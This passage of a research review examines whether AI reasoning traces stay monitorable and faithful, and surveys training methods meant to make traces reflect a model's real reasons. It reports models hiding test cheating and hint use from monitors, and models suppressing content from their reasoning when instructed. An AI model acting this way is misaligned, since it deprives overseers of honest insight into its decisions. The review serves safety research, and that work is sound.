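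If this is right, developers can't easily avoid the problem, because lower perplexity also makes a pretrained model better at almost everything else. The post calls for all frontier companies to publish the relationship between perplexity and no-trace capability, as OpenAI has done. Comparisons between companies would need care, since perplexity depends on the text and on how a model divides it into tokens.

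Architecture could add to the effect. The post cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, a design that sends each token through the same layers more than once. A loop allows more steps of computation before the model has to write anything.

#### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that many of the properties that let people monitor these models are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute had expected in May, when it published its concerns about how oversight might erode.

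The researchers measured no-trace capability by giving models mathematics problems without letting them write any working. They expressed difficulty as the time a strong competition student would need. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models tested reached at most about 6 minutes.

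That is nearly a sevenfold increase, and OpenAI says the institute's results suggest a rise of about an order of magnitude. Both times are estimates of how hard the problems are for people. A student may spend much of the 40 minutes on algebra that the model does quickly, or on looking for a method that the model learned from its training text. The increase therefore doesn't mean that Astra carries out seven times as many steps in sequence. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which suggests that much of the gain comes from making better use of the available depth.

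The institute also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to do it throughout traces of tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures for how often models do anything similar in ordinary use, without such instructions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that developers and users typically have one frontier model monitor another by reading both its actions and its reasoning, so if either becomes harder to monitor, systems already in use are affected.

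### What changes when a task no longer needs written steps

If the results for mathematics are typical, the earlier models had to write out some of the steps to solve a problem that would take a student 20 minutes, while Astra can solve it without writing them out. Outcome rewards then stop reinforcing those steps, though the model may keep writing them even when it no longer needs them, as the vestigial reasoning hypothesis predicts.

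If a length penalty, a safety-trained style or random drift then changes the trace, the answers stay correct, so the outcome reward does not reverse the change. The text no longer has to be informative for the model to earn the reward, although every trace may look the same as before.

Astra's results fit this account. OpenAI attributes Astra's lower monitorability mostly to shorter, less informative traces, and says the model has less need to write out its reasoning and is less likely to do so. In one control test, OpenAI asked a factual question and told the model to think about something else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and answered correctly. The question depended on recall, so it did not restrict what Astra could write in its trace.

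The constraint still seems to hold for tasks that need written reasoning. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs inside ordinary, unrelated text. Astra can sometimes avoid detection when researchers instruct it to, but OpenAI thinks this may be largely limited to tasks that require little reasoning. As models become able to do more without written reasoning, more tasks fall into that group, so this reassurance applies to fewer tasks with each generation.

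Long projects differ from single mathematics problems because an agent that spends hours on a piece of software has to keep track of results, and much of that information will pass through written reasoning, files or tool calls. A monitor will therefore still have something to read. But a single decision within the project, such as whether to take a shortcut, may need no written reasoning.

### Why none of the measurements is a test of faithfulness

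Monitorability scores depend on the reader as well as the trace. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, make the point with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a trace T and an output Y, it is

I(T; Y) = Σ p(t, y) · ln( p(t, y) / (p(t) · p(y)) )

where the sum runs over all pairs of traces and outputs. If traces and outputs are independent, every logarithm is zero and no monitor can learn anything about the output from the trace. Anwar and colleagues show that some mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, because the monitor may fail to extract what is there, as a literal reader would with the coded Catalan numbers.

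A high score doesn't establish faithfulness either. A monitor may catch every case of cheating from a single revealing phrase in each trace, even if the rest of the trace misrepresents how the model solved the problem. Each test also measures one property that researchers chose beforehand, so a model could score well on hints and cheating even if its reasoning doesn't show that a patient's sex affected its diagnosis.

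No-trace capability measures what a model can do when it has to answer immediately. When allowed to reason in writing, the same model may work through the problem and rely on what it wrote, as smaller models did with loan decisions and anachronism questions. The measurement therefore identifies tasks where the trace might not affect the answer, but it doesn't establish that the trace has no effect.

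Controllability is an even weaker indicator of faithfulness. A model that follows an instruction to write its reasoning in lowercase can still describe its calculation accurately. The score also mixes ability with willingness, since part of one GPT-5.5 trace discusses whether to comply with the instruction. A model with no control over its reasoning can still write unfaithful traces, because training can lead it to omit things without choosing to.

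## Attempts to train traces that match the model's reasons

If training shapes what a model writes in its trace, different training should change how well the trace reflects the model's reasons. Several groups have tested this by giving models new examples to imitate, adding a reward, or changing how training turns rewards into weight updates. Most got more informative traces. It is harder to establish whether those traces are also more faithful, because the training may only have taught the model to pass the test.

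### Admitting a hint before learning to exploit it

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to state when a hint had influenced it, which they call verbalisation fine-tuning. They then trained it with a reward that favoured using hints.

The fine-tuning examples used two kinds of hint, a black square beside an option and a claim that the model had already chosen that option. When a hint changed the model's answer but the trace did not mention the hint, the researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet edit the reasoning the model had written for the same question without the hint. The edits added a statement that the hint had influenced the reasoning and changed the final answer to the hinted one. One edited trace includes the sentence "This prompt feature is now influencing my analysis." When a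 hint had not changed the answer, the example used the reasoning written without the hint, unedited.

The reinforcement learning that followed used seven kinds of hint, five of them new to the fine-tuned model. Each hint pointed to a wrong option, and the model earned a reward of 1 for choosing it. On the 10% of questions without a hint, it earned 1 for the correct answer. The reward ignored the trace. These are the averages for the five new hints:

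| First stage | Mention rate before reinforcement learning | Mention rate after | Responses that used a hint silently, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Verbalisation fine-tuning | 43% | 94% | 6% |
| Consistency training | 4% | 1% | 99% |

Consistency training teaches a model to reason as if the hint were not there. Before reinforcement learning, models trained this way used the hint without mentioning it in 2.5% of responses, compared with 6% after verbalisation fine-tuning. But reinforcement learning with the flawed reward then led all three models to follow the hints more than 99% of the time.

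The second stage was the same for every model, so the difference in their traces must come from the first. Pang and Wang's account of credit may explain why the mention rate kept rising. In the fine-tuned model, an admission usually leads to the hinted answer, so writing one raises the chance of reward. The original model rarely wrote admissions, so the reward had few to reinforce. In Yu and colleagues' experiment with a few worked examples, the outcome also depended on what the model wrote when training started.

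The 94% figure doesn't show that the model can tell when a hint has influenced it. After reinforcement learning, the hints determined nearly every answer, so a model that always said it had used the hint would have scored at least as well. A better test would also include hints that the model ignores.

### Letting another model predict the answer

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, penalise false admissions as well as missing ones. Their method has five steps:

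1. Make two versions of a question, usually one with a hint and one without.
2. Have the model answer both, and keep its trace for the version with the hint.
3. Show that trace and answer to a second language model, the simulator, which predicts the model's answer to the other version. The trace counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have the model rewrite its trace to state the hint's influence, and try up to ten times to get a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
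5. Train the model to make the successful traces more likely and the failed ones less likely, then repeat from the second step for up to six rounds.

For a question q with a successful trace and answer (t⁺, y⁺) and a failed pair (t⁻, y⁻), training minimises

L = −R · ln p(t⁺, y⁺ | q) − 0.4 · R · ln( 1 − p(t⁻, y⁻ | q) )

apart from a small constant that keeps the second logarithm finite. The weight R depends on whether the trace helped or misled the simulator, compared with a prediction from the answer alone. The model may still defer to a supposed Stanford professor. It only has to write a trace from which the simulator can tell whether it did.

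Hase and Potts trained models with up to 235 billion parameters on six kinds of hint and tested them on six others. Training raised the models' score by 35 points on a metric that is the square root of the one Xiong and colleagues used. In a direct comparison, Hase and Potts's method gained 27 points and verbalisation fine-tuning gained 5. In the original experiment on verbalisation fine-tuning, however, much of the benefit appeared only during the reinforcement learning that followed.

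The improvement was narrower than it appears from these numbers. When the second version was a different question on the same topic, such as one with "most" changed to "least", the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The training also did not carry over to hints that argue against an option. The models seem more likely to have learned to report one familiar kind of influence than to have learned a general habit of reporting their influences. A model with the general habit should report a professor's doubts about option C as readily as the professor's support for it.

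### Paying for disclosure

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, tried a direct reward for disclosure, along with two methods in which the model learns from a copy of itself instructed to explain the hint's role. In the reward version, a judge model checks in two separate calls whether the answer is the one the hint favours, and whether the trace gives the hint as a reason and commits to that answer. The model being trained earns 4 points if both are true, loses 2 if only one is, and gets 0 if neither is.

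As a side effect, training with this reward can make the model easier to influence, because a model that ignores the hint scores 0 while one that follows it openly scores 4. Some of the training prompts gave the model an incentive to deceive, and on those the highest-scoring response was to deceive and say so openly in the reasoning.

The study also improves on how researchers correct for chance in hint tests. Let p₁ be the share of responses with the favoured answer when the hint is present, p₀ the share when it is absent, and d the share of the favoured answers with the hint present that the monitor flags. At least a fraction R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ of those answers occurred because of the hint. The monitor's true detection rate on answers caused by the hint, c, then satisfies

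max( 0, (d + R − 1)/R ) ≤ c ≤ min( 1, d/R )

In the earlier example of a hint test, 30 of 100 answers switched with the hint, 3 switched without it, and 12 of the traces for the 30 switched answers mentioned the hint. This gives an R of 0.9 and a d of 0.4, so c lies between 33% and 44%. The corrected rate of 44% in that example is the upper limit, which holds only if none of the traces for chance switches mentioned the hint.

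Fu and colleagues tested three models on a separate benchmark, with three monitors not used in training. Scores based on the upper limit rose in all 27 combinations of model, method and monitor, and scores based on the lower limit rose in 26. The largest gain was for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with the reward, which rose from 46 to 76 out of 100 on the upper-limit score and from 37 to 62 on the lower-limit score. But the lower limit also rises if the hint becomes more influential, because R grows, so part of that gain could come from the side effect described above. Fu and colleagues say that better scores don't establish better faithfulness.

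### Weakening the direct route

The methods in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* leave the reward alone and change the update. The paper tests four ways to favour the route through the trace over the direct route from prompt to answer:

- The update mask stops answer tokens from attending to the prompt while the program computes the update.
- The gradient mask leaves that computation unchanged but prevents the update from strengthening the connections from prompt to answer.
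- CoT Gradient lets only the computation at the trace's tokens change the weights directly.
- FACT slightly distorts the network's representation of the prompt during the update, in the direction that does most harm, so that relying on it directly becomes less dependable.

In the first experiment, a one-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained on arithmetic prompts that included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. With the ordinary update, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses and seldom mentioned them. With each of the four changes, it mentioned them much more often. The researchers then altered the number in either the prompt or the trace and measured which change moved the answer more. The prompt's effect grew during ordinary training. With the first three changes, the trace mattered about as much as the prompt or more.

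The second task was to repair faulty programs, with a reward for passing visible tests. Every version learned to cheat by storing the expected outputs in a table. After ordinary training, the traces almost never showed the table, and the gradient mask did not improve this. The other three changes made the cheating much more visible in the trace but did not make it less common.

The third experiment used the mathematics training described earlier, in which wrong hints appear only at test time. CoT Gradient did not make the model follow the hints less often, but about 90% of the traces that followed a hint showed implicit signs of it. This share did not decline as it did under ordinary training. Accuracy without hints was the same. Because this training never rewarded mentioning a hint, the result is better evidence of a general change than a high score on hints like those in training.

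### Traces that predict the model's own output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a trace for making the model's output more predictable than the question alone does. The model writes n traces and outputs for the same question. The reward for rollout i is

rᵢ = (1/|yᵢ|) · [ ln π(yᵢ | q, tᵢ) − ln( (1/n) Σₖ π(yᵢ | q, tₖ) ) ]

where |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in the output. Suppose there are two rollouts, and the first has a one-token answer with probability 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after the other one. The average is 0.5, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. If the answer is equally likely after both traces, the reward is zero.

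The training also gives the same reward to all traces above the 75th percentile in each group, so it mainly encourages the less informative traces to improve. It penalizes the model for changing how it answers after a given question and trace. Without this penalty, the model could earn the reward by giving words private meanings, as in the coded Catalan numbers.

The clearest results come from a Qwen2.5-7B model that had learned in earlier training to cheat on programming tests while hiding the cheating from a monitor. The third row is a control run with a reward for longer traces.

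| Model | Programs that cheat | Correct programs | Cheating the monitor caught | False alarms | Mean trace length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 53 |
| Trained to be informative | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 237 |
| Trained to be longer | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 233 |

Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of programs to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. To find out why, Anwar and colleagues gave the trained model's traces to the original model. It then wrote correct programs 47.6% of the time, compared with 12.0% after its own traces. This showed that the original model could already use the new traces, and that training had mainly changed which traces the model wrote.

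Copying the output into the trace is an obvious way to earn this reward. About 35% of the new traces on this task contained some copying, but removing the copied parts lowered the detection rate only from 37.4% to 35.6%. Another task aimed to restore detail that a length penalty had removed from GPT-OSS-120B's traces. The length control scored slightly higher than the new method there, so longer text may account for much of the new method's gain on that task.

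A deeper limit of the objective is that it pushes the trace to agree with the answer, and may leave the reason for both unstated. For an applicant whom the loan model sometimes approves and sometimes rejects, a trace that ends with "likely to repay" makes approval highly predictable, so it can receive a good reward without mentioning nationality. Adding that nationality mattered would raise the reward only if it made the decision still more predictable.

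### A reward with no measurable effect

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. They trained Qwen3-8B with the reward

r = c · (1 + 0.3 · d)

where c is 1 for a correct decision and 0 otherwise, and d is 1 if finishing the trace leads to a different decision from cutting it short. The bonus is meant to make the decision depend on the reasoning, but a trace that reaches the right decision early gets none, even if the model used every word of it.

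The model's decision quality, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.536 before training, 0.520 after training for accuracy alone and 0.549 with the bonus. These differences are no larger than those between runs with different random seeds. The bonus also did not measurably increase the dependence it rewarded. Part of the problem is that when the model is confidently wrong, all the rollouts in a GRPO group make the same mistake, so the group has no effect on the weights.

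Mendi and Bent suggest that the decision depends more on whether there is a reasoning section than on its content. With its reasoning switched off, the untrained model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% when it reasoned first. Removing the reasoning can therefore put the model into a different mode of behaviour, whatever the text said. They offer this as an explanation and don't show that the reward caused it. Still, a reward for sensitivity to missing text could reinforce dependence on the presence of reasoning rather than on its content.

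### When the measure becomes the target

A trace trained to score well on a faithfulness measure is still shaped by training, which now favours whatever raises the score, whether or not it makes the trace more faithful. If the measure is how often a model mentions the hints it was given, the model can raise its score by saying it used hints it ignored. It can also pass a truncation test, which cuts the trace short to see whether the answer changes, by leaving its conclusion until the last line.

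*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, points out that researchers can turn many existing faithfulness tests into training objectives, but these tests don't fully check faithfulness. In work on models that control robots, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) defines a faithful trace as one whose steps cause the action. Checking this requires interventions on the trace, which are generally impractical to optimise directly. The paper therefore rewards a relaxed version of a condition that every faithful trace meets, but that some unfaithful ones may meet too.

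Some measures of faithfulness are weak even before anyone trains on them. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested automatic detectors on about 1,300 labelled traces. Three signals were moderately informative when the model's answer was correct, but this kind of detection failed when the answer was wrong. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* compared two models on hints that had changed their answers. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a distilled R1 model in 54.3%, but a measure of how much the answer depends on the trace scored the R1 model higher. Training on that measure might have favoured the habits of the model that acknowledged hints less often.

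Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, sampled several traces per question from three small chat models, scored the traces with one faithfulness measure, and trained each model to prefer the high-scoring ones. They then applied the measures they had not trained on. Four of their measures adapt the tests by Lanham and colleagues: truncation, inserted mistakes, paraphrase and filler. When they trained on one of these four, each of the other three improved in about two-thirds of cases, compared with the half expected by chance. Training for sensitivity to mistakes made the models less stable under paraphrase in 8 of 12 cases, possibly because a model that has learned to react to any change in its trace also reacts to changes that preserve the meaning.

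Another of their measures removes the knowledge behind a reasoning step from the model's weights and checks whether the answer changes. Training on this measure carried over better, improving the measures based on altered text in 47 of 55 cases. But the average gains were small, about 0.02 on scales that run from 0 or −1 to 1.

These results make it important to know how much each study's final test differs from its training. Testing with new kinds of hint, as in the work of Turpin and colleagues and of Hase and Potts, can expose memorised phrases, but a model that has learned to write convincing admissions will still pass. The experiment that altered a number in either the prompt or the trace is harder to pass that way, because it tests what changes the answer. The extra rewards that Yu and colleagues tried also pass a useful check, since rewarding either CIR or SR raised the other.

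Anwar and colleagues used several measures that they had not trained on. On the programming task, the share of traces that agreed with the program's actual behaviour rose from 7% to 79%, according to a separate judge, and cutting the trace changed the outcome about six times as much as before. The cutting measure is close to the training objective, since both compare the probability of an output after different text. On tests with harmful requests, monitors predicted the model's behaviour better after training, but cutting the trace had no greater effect than before, so the trace apparently had no more influence on the model's decisions.

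Nobody yet knows how long such gains last. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether theirs would survive further training or a model's attempts to evade monitoring, and Fu and colleagues did not test models instructed to conceal their reasons. The gains from verbalisation fine-tuning did survive a later round of reinforcement learning, but in that round admitting to the use of a hint made the rewarded answer more likely. A reward that gave the model a reason to hide its use of hints would be a much harder test.
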